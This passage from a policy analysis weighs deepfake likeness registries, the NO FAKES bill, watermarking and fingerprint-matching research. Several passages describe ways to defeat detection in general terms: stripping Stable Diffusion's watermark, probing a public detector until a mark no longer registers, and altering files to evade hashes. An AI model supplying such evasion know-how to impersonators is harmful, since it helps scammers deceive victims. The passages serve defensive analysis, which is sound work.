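YouTube has added a faster-acting remedy, the likeness claim, which can make a video unavailable. Rijo dates this to August 2026. PPC Land (2026) describes the August change as a new menu and new dispute categories added to existing rules. By its account, the person depicted or an authorised representative files the claim, so software alone doesn't decide to make a video unavailable. The uploader can argue that the person consented, that the video is parody, satire or in the public interest, that it involves no AI, or that the person isn't in it. A claim doesn't add a strike to the uploader's channel. Labelling the video as AI-generated or setting it to private doesn't prevent a claim.

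Other companies go further towards blocking, because they apply their registries in narrower places. In October 2024, Meta announced a test of face matching against "celeb-bait", scam adverts that use a famous person's image. When Meta's systems flag an advert as a possible scam and it appears to show a public figure, they compare the face with that person's Facebook and Instagram profile pictures. If the faces match and Meta confirms the scam, it blocks the advert. Meta said that it deletes the facial data from the advert after this single comparison, whatever the result, and that early tests were promising.

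This design can block more safely than YouTube's could because the face match is only part of the evidence. Meta compares faces only after it has picked out an advert as suspicious, whereas a face match on YouTube indicates only that the singer seems to be in the video. A genuine advert in which she promotes her own tour should never reach Meta's comparison, or should pass afterwards because it isn't a scam.

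Meta's approach is also less voluntary. It enrolled public figures itself and told them they could opt out, although it asked them to opt in when it brought the system to the UK and the European Union in 2025. Supporters who base their case on choice can defend YouTube's version more easily.

Companies that make voice and video generators can act even earlier, before a fake exists. In early 2024 the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs introduced a list of blocked "no-go voices" to stop people from cloning candidates in major elections, starting with those in the US and the UK. OpenAI recommended a similar list that year when it previewed its own voice-cloning model. Both lists are identity registries in the sense used here, because the software has to compare a new voice with stored ones. But an error hurts a different person. For example, someone who sounds like a prime minister might be unable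 to clone his own voice.

OpenAI's video app Sora, launched in 2025, had users who wanted to appear in videos record themselves for verification and then choose who could use their likeness. YouTube's avatars for short videos, introduced in May 2026, also start from a recording of the creator's face and voice.

| System | Whose face or voice | What it checks | What happens on a match |
|---|---|---|---|
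| YouTube, faces | Adults who enrol | New uploads | The person gets an alert and can request removal |
| YouTube, singing | Artists who enrol | Songs and videos on YouTube | The artist requests removal or leaves it up |
| Meta, as announced in 2024 | Public figures, some enrolled by Meta | Adverts already under suspicion | Meta blocks the advert if it is a scam |
| ElevenLabs, as announced in 2024 | Candidates chosen by the company | Requests to clone a voice | The software refuses |
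| Sora, now discontinued | Users who recorded themselves | Requests to use a likeness | The app allows only the uses that the person permitted |

Controls at the generator stop a fake before anyone sees it, but they work only if someone uses a generator that has them. The Star's report describes a widely shared video of Brad Pitt fighting Tom Cruise on a rooftop. An Irish director made it in February 2026 with a two-sentence prompt to Seedance 2.0, a tool from the Chinese company ByteDance. Sora's permission system couldn't stop a video made with Seedance, and OpenAI said in March that it was closing the Sora app anyway. A platform can check uploads without the cooperation of whoever made the generator.

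### What the agencies want

The talent agencies support YouTube's alerts, but their reasoning supports stronger protection. Bryan Lourd, CAA's chief executive, praised the partnership for giving talent more control over their digital likeness and "how and where it is used". Jason Newman of the management company Untitled Entertainment called a performer's face, body and manner their "real estate". Landowners usually expect people to ask before building on their land, and often to pay, rather than waiting for an alert that somebody has built there and then asking a third party to consider removing it.

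YouTube has so far offered control but not payment. Rights holders who find their music through Content ID can take advertising revenue from the video instead of blocking it. Likeness claims don't offer this option, and *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* (Flynn, 2026) reports that artists can't yet earn from the videos that the singing tool finds. Diab told Flynn that control and choice come first and may lead to other opportunities. YouTube had already said in March that it was considering payment for faces.

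Payment would change the registry's purpose. A singer with a share of the revenue would have a reason to leave popular imitations online, including some that mislead her fans. Payment would also give many more people a reason to enrol.

CAA keeps its own registry, the CAA Vault, which stores scans of clients' faces, bodies and voices. BTW Media describes it as a joint project with the technology company Veritone. The vault gives studios a source of authorised digital doubles but doesn't search for fakes. Supplying authorised doubles serves Lourd's idea of control more directly than a list of matches does, though only for people with a powerful agent.

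### One platform or several

YouTube's registry covers only YouTube. Daddy Yankee, the Puerto Rican singer, endorsed the December launch, saying that the tool lets artists "keep control over what is truly theirs". But enrolling with YouTube would not have stopped an earlier fake of his voice from spreading on TikTok. The University of Florida's *AI learned to sing in Spanish. Latin artists need to get paid* (2026) describes that fake, a reggaetón song with a cloned Bad Bunny voice and fake verses by Daddy Yankee and Justin Bieber.

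The obvious remedy is a shared registry, in which a singer would enrol once and every participating platform would look for her. StopNCII does this for files, but it is harder to do for people. Any company can compute a PDQ code and get the same result, whereas a face template works only with the network that produced it, so TikTok's system could not use the template YouTube's made of the singer. The platforms would have to adopt the same recognition software, and would then all share its mistakes, or pass around her selfie and voice recordings so that each could build its own template. Passing them around would give more companies copies of her most personal data.

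YouTube proposes neither in its announcements. It prefers to run its own system and support a law that binds everyone, the NO FAKES bill. Leslie Miller, its head of government affairs, calls the bill a blueprint for other countries. But the bill wouldn't require any of YouTube's competitors to look for the people in their videos. For now the singer would have to enrol separately with each platform that offers a registry and keep searching by hand on the ones that don't.

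## The case against building either

Some critics would rather accept gaps in enforcement between platforms than have a registry fill them. Free-speech groups argue that automatic matching will take down satire, news and biography along with frauds. Other critics accept that someone must act against fakes but think the makers of generators should do it, because a fake already exists by the time a platform checks an upload.

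### Removal before anyone judges

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, is a leading opponent of the NO FAKES bill. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, have raised similar concerns. Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress*, a post on EFF's Deeplinks blog, that the bill would add a layer of censorship to existing removal systems. *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* (Mullin, 2026) describes a letter in which EFF and other civil society groups compare the bill to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, under which platforms take material down when somebody claims to own it. The groups say the bill would bring the worst features of that system to a much wider range of expression.

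Suppose the singer has made a genuine advert for a bank, and a comedian responds with a realistic AI video in which she sings the bank's overdraft charges. Under the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), she can send the platform a notice stating her good-faith belief that the video is an unauthorised replica and that none of the bill's exceptions applies. If the platform removes the video to keep its safe harbour, only the singer, whom the video mocks, has had to consider whether it is satire, and a court would consider the question only if somebody sued.

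The penalties give the platform little reason to consider it either. If it keeps the video up and a court later rejects the satire defence, it owes the singer at least $25,000 plus her legal fees. The bill sets no penalty for removing a lawful joke. Suppose the video earns the platform $10, its staff are 95% sure a court would call it satire, and one complainant in 50 sues. The expected cost of keeping it up is 0.05 × 0.02 × $25,000, or $25, before legal fees. These figures are invented but modest, and on them a company that cares only about money would remove a video it believes is almost certainly lawful.

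The bill does limit a platform's liability to actual damages if the platform reasonably believed that a video wasn't a digital replica, for instance because the imitation was too crude. This protection doesn't cover a platform that recognised a realistic replica but reasonably took it for satire, so satire that uses realistic replicas has less protection than satire that uses crude imitations.

The comedian faces pressure too. An individual who loses owes at least $5,000 per work plus the singer's legal fees. If he wins, he recovers his own fees only if the court finds that she didn't sue in good faith. She can also find out who he is, because a federal court clerk must issue a subpoena for an uploader's identity if she submits a valid notice and a properly sworn statement of purpose. No judge has to look at the video first. That matters little to a comedian who performs under his own name,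 but a local official's anonymous critic might well decide to stay quiet.

The staydown duty then extends a mistaken removal to later copies of the file, whereas the bill's exceptions protect particular uses of a replica. The committee widened this mismatch when it amended the bill, because the original text excepted replicas "produced or used" for news or satire and the amended text excepts only those "used" that way. The same file can therefore be unlawful in one place and lawful in another. If a consumer programme uploads the whole casino clip with a warning in the description, the news exception should cover it, but its fingerprint is identical to the scammer's. A platform could have somebody read the description, but the safe harbour doesn't expressly allow for a copy posted for a different, lawful purpose. Outsiders couldn't easily spot a pattern of such errors either, since they generally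 can't inspect the lists that platforms already share.

An identity registry catches more, because it finds the overdraft song without anyone sending a notice. YouTube's reviewers weigh parody and public interest before they remove a match, but they apply company policy, and YouTube can change that policy or replace the reviewers with software at any time.

### What the bill's supporters say

The Council for Innovation Promotion (C4IP), which campaigns for strong intellectual property rights, responds directly to EFF in *Fact Check* (2026). It calls the prediction of over-censorship speculation and contrasts it with harm that people are already suffering. It argues that anyone whose work a platform wrongly flags would have legal recourse, whereas many deepfake victims have none today because their rights depend on which state they live in.

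C4IP also points to the penalties for false notices, though it was writing about an earlier version of the bill, which set a minimum of $5,000. The current version sets $25,000 per notice, or the injured party's losses and legal costs if those are higher. It also treats a failure to consider the exceptions in good faith as a knowing falsehood, so a manager who sends notices in bulk without watching the videos risks these penalties.

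The Trump administration's legislative framework for AI, which the record labels' trade body RIAA quotes in support of the bill, recommends federal protection against unauthorised replicas, with clear exceptions for parody, satire and news. It also recommends that Congress stop people from abusing the system to stifle speech.

These safeguards would deter people who lie or don't bother to look, but they would do much less about people who are sincerely mistaken. The subject of a cruel joke is seldom the best judge of whether it is satire. A singer who watches the overdraft video, thinks about it and honestly decides that it is merely an insult has acted in good faith and isn't liable. The comedian has recourse, but he needs time and money to use it.

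EFF overstates its case in one respect, by saying in its post that the bill would create a property right in a person's look, voice and "general style". The bill covers only a highly realistic, computer-generated representation that people can readily identify as the individual's own voice or likeness. It doesn't cover a band that writes songs in Eminem's style and performs them in its own voices. The committee also added a limit so that someone whose AI-generated character happens to look like a stranger isn't liable if the stranger isn't publicly known or the likeness has no commercial value.

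According to Complete Music Update (2026), EFF also fears that the performers the bill is meant to help could license their likeness to a studio or label on terms that leave them worse off, and it finds the bill's limits on such deals too weak. Those limits cap a living adult's licence at ten years and require a signed contract with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. They don't apply where a union agreement covers digital replicas. A reasonably specific description can still be broad, and a new artist signing with a major label has little power to narrow it.

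### Cruz and the mayoral videos

Cruz and two other Republicans raised free-speech concerns in the June committee session. Cruz questioned whether the text protected AI parody well enough, but he did not block it. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026) announced a unanimous result.

On 30 September Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips the vote but fails if any senator objects. Cruz objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), relaying Politico, reports that he asked whether the bill might cover the AI images and videos that President Trump shares on social media, or satire from sites like The Onion. Blackburn replied that it posed no threat to free speech and was a tool against scams that would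 plainly be illegal offline. Coons called it the most "ready-to-go" AI bill, after hearings, technical advice and committee amendments. Cruz offered to work with Blackburn on the text but said that "at least as of now, I object".

Cruz pointed instead to his own law on sexual images, the Take It Down Act. Satire is seldom at stake when somebody posts a fake nude, and none of the NO FAKES bill's exceptions apply to sexually explicit replicas. He worries about Congress applying similar requirements to non-sexual replicas, many of which depict politicians.

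According to Reclaim The Net, a site that campaigns against online censorship, Cruz objected again on 17 November, this time citing a set of AI-generated videos about the Los Angeles mayoral race. Blackburn answered that the bill contains explicit exceptions. The bill has five such exceptions. To test them, suppose that a supporter of one candidate posts a two-minute video in which a realistic copy of the sitting mayor auctions the city's potholes.

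| Exception in S. 4591 | Would it protect the pothole video? |
|---|---|
| A genuine news, public affairs or sports broadcast or account, if the replica is relevant to its subject | It protects a news report about the video. The video itself qualifies only if a court accepts a partisan sketch as a public affairs "account". |
| A documentary, historical or biographical portrayal, with some fictionalisation, unless it gives a false impression of authenticity | Probably not, since an imaginary auction is hardly biography. |
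| Genuine commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody, if the use is consistent with the public interest | Very likely. |
| A fleeting or negligible use | No, because the mayor is on screen throughout. |
| An advert for one of the purposes above, if the replica is relevant to the work advertised | Doubtful for a paid campaign advert, which promotes a candidate and not a work. |

Blackburn has the stronger argument about what the text permits. One exception fits the pothole video well, and a judge would probably apply it. The exception would fit much less well if the video were a realistic fake of the mayor admitting to bribes with no sign of a joke, and most people would want that video to lose in court.

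Cruz's objection is stronger on timing. The video matters until election day, and a platform that receives the mayor's notice in the last fortnight has a strong incentive to remove it at once. To get it back, the supporter must send a notarised counter-notice, and the platform must then wait at least 14 days before it may choose to restore the video. The exception would protect him from paying damages but wouldn't keep his video online until election day.

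A caption reading "made with AI" wouldn't settle the matter either. Under the bill, disclosing the use of AI or the lack of permission is no defence in court, although a caption might help to show that the maker was joking. The bill also leaves states free to apply their own laws on election-related replicas, so the supporter might satisfy the federal exception and still face a state claim.

Suppose a stranger then reposts the pothole video with the caption "leaked footage", and the mayor reasonably reports the repost. The supporter's original can stay up because he posted it before the notice, but when his friends later share the same file as the joke it was, their copies match the fingerprint of the stranger's repost. The five exceptions don't change which files a fingerprint matches, so only a person reviewing each match could apply them, and the bill doesn't require that review.

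### Marking fakes where they are made

The other critics would leave uploads alone and have generators identify their own output. Young and colleagues describe the main techniques. Provenance metadata is a record, attached to a file, of how the file was made and edited. Under C2PA, an open standard that Microsoft helped to found, the generator signs this record cryptographically. Altering the record breaks the signature, which a viewer's software can detect. A watermark is a hidden message that the generator embeds by making changes throughout the picture or sound that are too slight for people to notice. A decoder can later recover the message, often even after editing.

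Metadata and watermarks each cover a weakness of the other. Taking a screenshot strips out a file's metadata, but a watermark may survive and carry a number that leads back to the stored record. Young and colleagues therefore recommend that companies offering AI generators use the two together.

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that it is artificial. The marking must be effective, robust, reliable and interoperable as far as is technically feasible, taking account of cost and the state of the art. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt, as are those that don't substantially alter what the user put in. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, and the European Commission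 later proposed more time for generators already on the market.

A neighbouring provision, Article 50(4), requires people who use AI professionally to disclose when content is a deepfake. If the work is evidently satirical or artistic, they need only disclose this in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A discreet label on the pothole video would satisfy European law, but it would not be a defence under the American bill.

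The difference comes from two ideas of what is wrong with a deepfake. One is that viewers believe something false, and a reliable label fixes most of that without anybody having to remove anything. The other is that somebody used the singer's face and voice without asking. A label doesn't fix that, because fans can enjoy a fake song in her voice while knowing it is fake. Blackburn and Coons hold the second idea, which is why their bill creates a property right. That idea is surely correct for sexual images, but the first is more plausible for political satire, since voters couldn't mock a mayor if they needed the mayor's permission.

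Marking would also help registries, because YouTube's reviewers could tell the singer's real interviews from clones much faster if every clone carried a mark. But a replica she licensed for an advert would carry the same mark as the casino clip.

Marking would still require platforms to act. Young and colleagues want social media sites to check C2PA records by default, show users the results and preserve details of where a file was edited. They also warn of what they call reversal attacks, which make real material look synthetic or synthetic material look real. For instance, a politician's ally could use an AI editor to change a patch of sky in an authentic, damaging photograph, then cite the resulting AI label as evidence that the photograph is fake. One remedy they propose is to show viewers which part of the picture changed.

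A public detector also lets anyone keep altering a fake and testing it until the watermark no longer registers. The Microsoft team therefore advises companies to add extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before opening their detectors to everyone.

### Liability for the tools

Generators could also check consent before they copy anybody, as the blocked-voice lists at some companies already do. S. 4591 doesn't require that, but it does go after some tools directly. Apart from its rules for platforms, it makes people liable for distributing a product or service that meets any one of three tests:

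- its maker designed it primarily to produce replicas of a specifically identified person, or several such people, without permission;
- it has only limited commercially significant use apart from that;
- its maker, or someone working with the maker, promotes it for that purpose.

An app advertised as an Eminem voice generator would fail the third test, and a downloadable voice model trained only on the singer's recordings would probably fail the first. A website whose main business is offering such tools can't use the platform safe harbour. For each product, an individual owes at least $5,000 and a company at least $25,000, while a platform that made no good-faith effort to follow the rules owes at least $750,000. If actual losses and the maker's profits come to more, that amount is owed instead.

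Critics who worry about speech should find this approach more attractive than takedowns, because it regulates a product without anyone having to judge individual videos. The bill shields the providers of tools that fail none of the three tests, so the maker of a general-purpose generator isn't liable when a satirist uses it. But the shield also covers voice cloners that copy anybody from a short recording and apps that put any face into any video. These tools aren't built around a "specifically identified" person, so their makers are liable only if they promote them for copying someone in particular. The casino scammer could still copy the singer's voice with a general tool and a clip of the singer talking.

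Even for tools that imitate a single person, the bill does less about re-uploads than it does for fakes. A platform that receives a notice about a cloned-voice model must take down that model, but its duty to remove later copies covers only works that contain a replica. If somebody uploads the model again under another name, the singer has to send another notice.

### Tools that nobody can oblige to mark

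Supporters of registries reply that the worst offenders will use software that neither source-side proposal can reach. Anyone can download an open model and run it on a home computer, where no company sees the request or checks for consent. Marking is also easy to remove there. The code Stability AI published for its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 added an invisible watermark, which users could switch off by disabling a single line.

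This reply is persuasive because fakers choose their tools. Suppose that of 1,000 synthetic celebrity videos, 950 are jokes and fan tributes made with well-known apps that mark their output, and 50 are scams made with a model chosen because it leaves no mark. Marking covers 95% of the videos but none of the scams. Courts can't easily help either if the model's publisher is anonymous or abroad.

The reply is weaker for people who take no such care. A teenager who makes a humiliating video of a teacher will probably use whichever app is popular, and an app that refuses the request or marks the video may be enough to stop or expose him. Laws aimed at tools can reduce this casual abuse without anyone searching uploads for faces. They do little against the casino scammer, and because of people like him, a platform that reads marks can't treat a missing mark as evidence that a video is genuine.

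## Can matching catch a fake that nobody has reported?

If the casino scammer's software leaves no mark, a platform can recognise the clips only by comparing how they look or sound with something it has stored. This makes it fairly risky for the scammer to repost an altered version of a reported clip. Making a new clip is much safer, and telephoning people avoids the platforms altogether.

### Altered copies

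An altered copy of a listed file may match the list even if nobody has reported that version. In October 2026 Kazempourradi and colleagues measured how often this happens with 35 publicly available fingerprinting methods: 21 for images, six for audio and eight for video. They put original files in a registry, made altered copies, and counted how often each method traced a copy back to its original. The alterations were of 79 kinds, such as compression, cropping, added captions and background noise.

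For images, the registry held 98,985 product photographs from online shop listings. The team altered 2,000 of them in 35 ways. A copy counted as detected only if the method ranked the right original first and the similarity passed a threshold, which the team set so that about one in ten million comparisons between unrelated photographs would pass.

| Image fingerprint | Altered copies detected | Free for companies to use |
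|---|---|---|
| Winner of a 2021 copy-detection contest | 75.5% | No |
| SSCD | 71.2% | No |
| DINOv2, a general-purpose image network | 65.0% | Yes |
| PDQ, also checking mirrored and turned versions | 54.6% | Yes |
| PDQ | 49.5% | Yes |
| pHash, 64 bits | 37.3% | Yes |

Companies can't freely use the top two because their developers trained them on pictures licensed only for non-commercial use. A large platform could train something similar on its own pictures, so 75.5% is a reasonable guide to what a well-funded company could achieve. The lists that victims rely on use methods closer to the bottom of the table, such as PDQ and PhotoDNA, which StopNCII uses for photographs.

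The benchmark gives each kind of change equal weight, so PDQ's 49.5% doesn't mean that it misses half of the copies people post. Almost every method coped with compression, resizing and changes of colour, and PDQ's failures came mostly from changes of shape. On photographs cropped to the middle 70% of each side, PDQ never ranked the right original first, while a smaller version of DINOv2 did so for 91% of them and SSCD for 98%. The best method traced 18% of screenshots, and PDQ traced none. PDQ should catch about 80 of every 100 reposts of a picture if 80 are merely recompressed and 20 are screenshots, but only about 20 if the proportions are reversed. Nobody has published these proportions for deepfakes.

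The team also changed only part of a picture, for example by pasting in something else or replacing a label. With a looser threshold, SSCD still matched 99% of pictures when the edit covered 1% of the area, but only 33% when it covered a quarter. A casino clip with a new web address in the corner would probably still match, but one with a new background might not.

These results depend heavily on what the operator treats as a separate picture. Online sellers reuse the same design on many products, and the team removed about 6,000 near-duplicates from the registry before scoring. When they left the near-duplicates in and counted them as different pictures, detection fell to 24% or less for every method, because the threshold had to be strict enough to tell them apart. A list of celebrity fakes could have the same problem if it held hundreds of clips of one singer at one microphone. Its operator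 could avoid most of the problem by grouping such clips under one entry.

Audio fingerprints did better, although the team tested them with a looser threshold, intended to allow false matches for 1% of unregistered recordings. A neural music fingerprint detected 86.2% of altered recordings, but its developers had trained it on music from the same archive, which may have helped. The open-source Chromaprint detected 70.4%. It also found every five-second excerpt from a 30-second track and handled speech about as well as music. A list should therefore work well against reposts of the fake Eminem song, including short extracts.

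For video, the best method detected 65.2% of altered clips, TMK+PDQF 63.1% and vPDQ 57.7%. These figures overstate how well the methods work, because they wrongly matched between 3% and 7% of unregistered clips, against a target of 1%. The test was also small, with 120 registered clips.

Kazempourradi and colleagues estimate that computing codes for a million images costs $1.29 with PDQ and $2.81 with the contest winner, before decoding the files, so cost is not the main reason to keep using the weaker hashes. Young and colleagues warn that fingerprinting is expensive to scale. The expense may come from searching a very large registry, which Kazempourradi and colleagues didn't time.

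Privacy is a better reason for StopNCII to be wary of a fingerprint that keeps more detail, even if it would catch more copies, because users give StopNCII codes for naked pictures of themselves. The team trained a program to rebuild small pictures from the stored codes. The pictures it rebuilt from DINOv2's codes had recognisable colours, layouts and types of object, and 1.7% were good enough to pick out the original from 5,000 pictures, compared with 0.2% for PDQ.

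### Deliberate alteration

The copies in those tests went through routine changes. People who try to defeat a hash can evade matching more effectively, often with changes that viewers wouldn't notice. This applies to the strongest fingerprints as well as PDQ.

Recent defences recover much of the loss under certain conditions. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents DualShield, which works with existing neural hashes. Before publishing a picture, its owner adjusts it imperceptibly so that later copies are easier to recognise. When somebody uploads a possible copy, the platform adds slight random noise to both pictures, compares them many times and uses the most common result. Across eight hashes, DualShield cut the success rate from 98.6% to 11.8% for attackers who knew exactly how the system worked, and from 20.6% to 1.3% for attackers without inside knowledge.

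DualShield suits copyright owners better than victims of deepfakes. The singer could adjust her own press photographs, but not the casino clip, because the scammer publishes it. DualShield also requires the platform to have the original picture or many noisy versions of its code, whereas StopNCII passes on a single code.

Another approach is to train the hash on attacked pictures. Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025) did this in *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* with DinoHash, a 96-bit code derived from DINOv2. They report that it kept, on average, 12% more of its bits through common changes than the best earlier methods. In the October benchmark, DinoHash ranked the right original first for 76.9% of altered images but detected only 23.7% of them. One likely reason is that Singhi and colleagues calculate false matches as if the 96 bits were independent coin tosses. Kazempourradi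 and colleagues set their thresholds using real photographs, whose hashes have much more in common than random bits would, so they needed a stricter cut-off.

### Why a file hash misses a new fake

A better hash wouldn't help when the scammer films a new script against a new background. A PDQ hash records patterns of light and dark, not who is in the frame, so the new clip's frames differ from the old clip's about as much as portraits of two different people would.

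The October benchmark includes a close equivalent. Kazempourradi and colleagues searched the registry with different photographs of products it already contained. PDQ matched none of them to the registered photograph, and no method matched more than 0.7%. Different photographs of one singer should give much the same result.

Loosening the threshold wouldn't help much either, because a cut-off loose enough to catch the new fake would also catch the singer's genuine interviews.

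Matching can sometimes catch an unreported fake that reuses footage from a reported one. If the scammer keeps the same video of the singer and changes only her mouth and the soundtrack, most of the picture stays the same, so the new fake may well match the reported clip's entry as an altered copy. But if the underlying video is a real interview, that entry may also match the interview.

Singhi and colleagues suggest running a detector on pictures that match nothing in the registry, to estimate whether they came from an AI generator. This could flag a fake that nobody has reported, but it would flag a fan's AI-generated tribute just as readily, since it looks for signs of AI and not for the singer. They also note that existing detectors tend to do badly on generators they weren't trained on, which is a serious weakness when the scammer chooses the generator.

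### Does a cloned voice count as the person?

An identity registry can find the new clip only if its software matches the cloned voice to the singer's. Security researchers have studied such matches closely because, in a bank's voice check, the same match is an error that can give a fraudster access to somebody's account.

*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) tests three cloning systems against a leading speaker-verification model, which had a false acceptance rate of just 0.01% on genuine users. Clones from all three passed at high rates. Their average similarity to the real speaker was above 0.55, while two genuine recordings of one person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8. For *When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough* (2025), researchers cloned each participant's voice in four ways, using between one sentence and all of that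 person's recordings. Every clone scored above 0.70 on a different verification model. The two sets of scores aren't comparable, because each model has its own scale, but both suggest a good clone gets close to the real voice.

The bank has an easier job than the registry, though, because it compares a caller only with the customer the caller claims to be, while a registry has to compare each upload with everyone enrolled.

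Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, tested this harder task on professional Japanese voice actors. Kato collected about 63 hours of speech from 1,168 actors, cut it into segments of three to four seconds, and enrolled about 1,100 of the actors in a registry. Two cloning systems, Seed-VC and Irodori-TTS, then imitated 120 enrolled actors each, and a third, GPT-SoVITS, imitated 40. Kato set the match threshold using real speech, at the point where false matches and missed matches were equally common, and counted how many clones still matched the actor they imitated. The test used two recognition models, one trained on Japanese voice actors and the other mostly on English speakers.

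| Cloning system | Clones recognised by the voice-actor model | Clones recognised by the general model |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-VC | 81.8% | 68.2% |
| Irodori-TTS | 67.5% | 51.0% |
| GPT-SoVITS, version 4 | 64.2% | 51.2% |
| GPT-SoVITS, version 1 | 2.9% | 7.1% |

The clones drew on some of the same recordings that Kato used to enrol the actors, so the rates may be lower for clones made from other recordings. But GPT-SoVITS worked from automatic transcripts that may have contained errors, and a careful user might get more recognisable clones from it.

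The registry misses mainly poor clones, which should fool fewer people. Still, the better model missed 18% of the clones from the best system. Kato worries about clones that a listener would take for the actor but that score too low to match.

The missed clones still seem to carry enough information about the speaker. When Kato compared all 2,640 clones with each other, a clone's nearest neighbour was another clone of the same actor at least 95% of the time. Clones of one person are close to each other but some distance from that person's real voice. A registry might therefore catch more fakes if it stored a few reported clones of the singer alongside her genuine recordings and used both to look for new ones. Kato's clones of each actor came from the same reference recordings, so this would need testing on fakes made by different people.

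### Compression, short clips and sound-alikes

Compression doesn't explain the gap between real and cloned voices. Kato put both through the same MP3 compression and removed the same high frequencies, and a simple classifier could still tell them apart about as well as before. Its accuracy went from 85.7% to 86.5% with the general model's measurements and from 72.9% to 69.7% with the voice-actor model's. The test didn't measure how many matches would be lost to a platform's own compression.

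*Investigation of Zero-shot Text-to-Speech Models for Enhancing Short-Utterance Speaker Verification* (2025) notes that verification systems still struggle with short clips, and that cloning becomes much less stable when the software has only a short sample to copy. A five-second fake gives the registry little audio to compare, but a scammer with only five seconds of the singer's voice may not make a good fake.

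Recognition is much less accurate across different recordings, even without cloning. A combination of four recognition models gave the wrong name for 2.6% of genuine segments when it could compare them with others from the same recording, and for 13.0% when it had to use a different recording. The second case is the usual one for a registry, because the singer enrols with one recording and the fake appears in another. Changes of style can also cause errors. Kato cites a study by Yamamoto and colleagues of ten voice actors, in which the error rate rose from 2.6% when the actors kept to one style to 25.1% across different character voices. A singer who whispers one song and belts out the next may pose a similar problem.

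Matching can also produce false matches between people who sound alike. Kato cloned 65 freelance actors who weren't in the registry, so every match was wrong. With the general model, about half of these clones (46.4% for one cloning system and 54.4% for the other) matched somebody who was enrolled. With the voice-actor model, the figures were 17.9% and 13.6%. The freelancers' real voices produced false matches almost as often, so the resemblance between the actors caused the errors, not the cloning. Kato also generated 60 voices from written descriptions, without deliberately copying anyone, and the two models matched 11.7% and 16.7% of them to an enrolled actor.

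When Kato tightened the threshold so that only 1% of comparisons between different real speakers matched, the general model recognised 14.2% of the Seed-VC clones, down from 68.2%. The voice-actor model recognised 57.1%. A platform with a large registry would need a false-match rate several orders of magnitude below 1%, so neither figure is a safe estimate of what it would catch.

Voice actors are unusually hard to tell apart because they have trained voices and perform in many styles. By Kato's measure, they were 1.7 to 4.3 times as hard to tell apart as members of the Japanese public. An ordinary person's voice may be easier to find, and a professional singer's is probably somewhere in between. Given these results, YouTube's apparent plan to use speaking voices to confirm a face match makes sense, because a voice that is too ambiguous to search with can still be useful as supporting evidence.

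### Does a swapped face count as the person?

Face matching should do better because of how some face-swapping software works. *FaceSwapGuard* (2025) covers two such programs, FaceShifter and SimSwap. Both use a recognition-style network to turn a photograph of the person into a description of their identity, then generate a face to fit it. A registry's template is the same kind of description, so a swap that works well should score close to the person's template, much as the casino clip did in the earlier two-number example.

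*FaceSwapGuard* aims to protect people by altering their photographs so that face swaps made from them look like somebody else. It measures success by how much the match between the swap and the real person falls, using three academic face recognition models and three commercial services. This measure makes sense only if swaps made from unaltered photographs match the real person.

*Face Deepfakes* (2025) sets out a fuller test, with fakes of 36 people made using five methods. Of the 25 videos of each person, the researchers used 24 to make fakes and kept one as that person's enrolment video. The test covers face swaps, which put one person's features onto another's head, and re-enactment, which makes a person's own face copy somebody else's expressions. Re-enactment should be the easier case for a registry, since the face on the screen is originally the protected person's own.

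Neither design reproduces the conditions on a video platform, where the singer may appear for two seconds, in profile, in a clip that several services have already compressed. Only the platforms could measure how well matching works under those conditions, and YouTube hasn't published a detection rate.

### Calls, messages and adverts

Much impersonation never involves a public upload. The FTC reports that nearly 30% of people who lost money to a scam in 2025 said it began on social media, and that these scams took $2.1 billion. PPC Land gives the agency's figures for other routes, including $1.1 billion for scams that began on a website or app and $1.1 billion for phone calls. WhatsApp, where most conversations are private and encrypted, accounted for $425 million of the social media losses. Phone calls and WhatsApp together made up about 35% of the $4.3 billion lost through these three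 routes.

Facebook and Instagram accounted for just over $1 billion, or about 24%. Some of that also began in private messages, so this is roughly the most that Meta could have reached by checking public posts and adverts there.

These figures cover every kind of fraud, and most fraudsters don't need a deepfake. People reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, according to the FTC. Some of the costliest cases began with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, which a registry of faces or voices would not have detected.

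The FBI's figures are more relevant. Its report for 2025 was the first to count scams involving AI separately, and KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, or about $40,000 per complaint. The count includes fake profiles and identity documents as well as voice clones and videos. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the FBI thinks the count may be too low, which is plausible because a victim fooled by a cloned voice may never find out.

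About 70% of those losses, $632 million, came from investment scams. A registry can help most with these, because AARP, the American association for older people, lists deepfakes in investment schemes among the main uses of AI in fraud. A fake celebrity endorsement works best when many people see it, so the scammer has a reason to post it publicly or buy an advert. A platform can check adverts before showing them, as Meta does in its celebrity scam test, but a registry that covers only ordinary uploads will miss fakes in adverts.

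AARP's other example is the "family in distress" call, in which a fraudster clones a relative's voice and urgently asks for money. The relative probably hasn't enrolled anywhere, and the call leaves no file for a platform to check. A phone company could look for clones only by analysing private conversations, which is far more intrusive than scanning public videos. Older people, who are especially exposed, reported $352 million of the AI-related losses, and the FTC found that phone calls were the costliest contact method for people aged 80 and over.

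The telephone was the starting point for 11% of the scams with losses reported to the FTC, but for 26% of the complaints in Fraud.org's *New Report* on the top scams of 2025, compared with 48% for internet platforms other than email. On either count, upload matching can't reach a large share of fraud, and it can't reach intimate images that people share through private channels.

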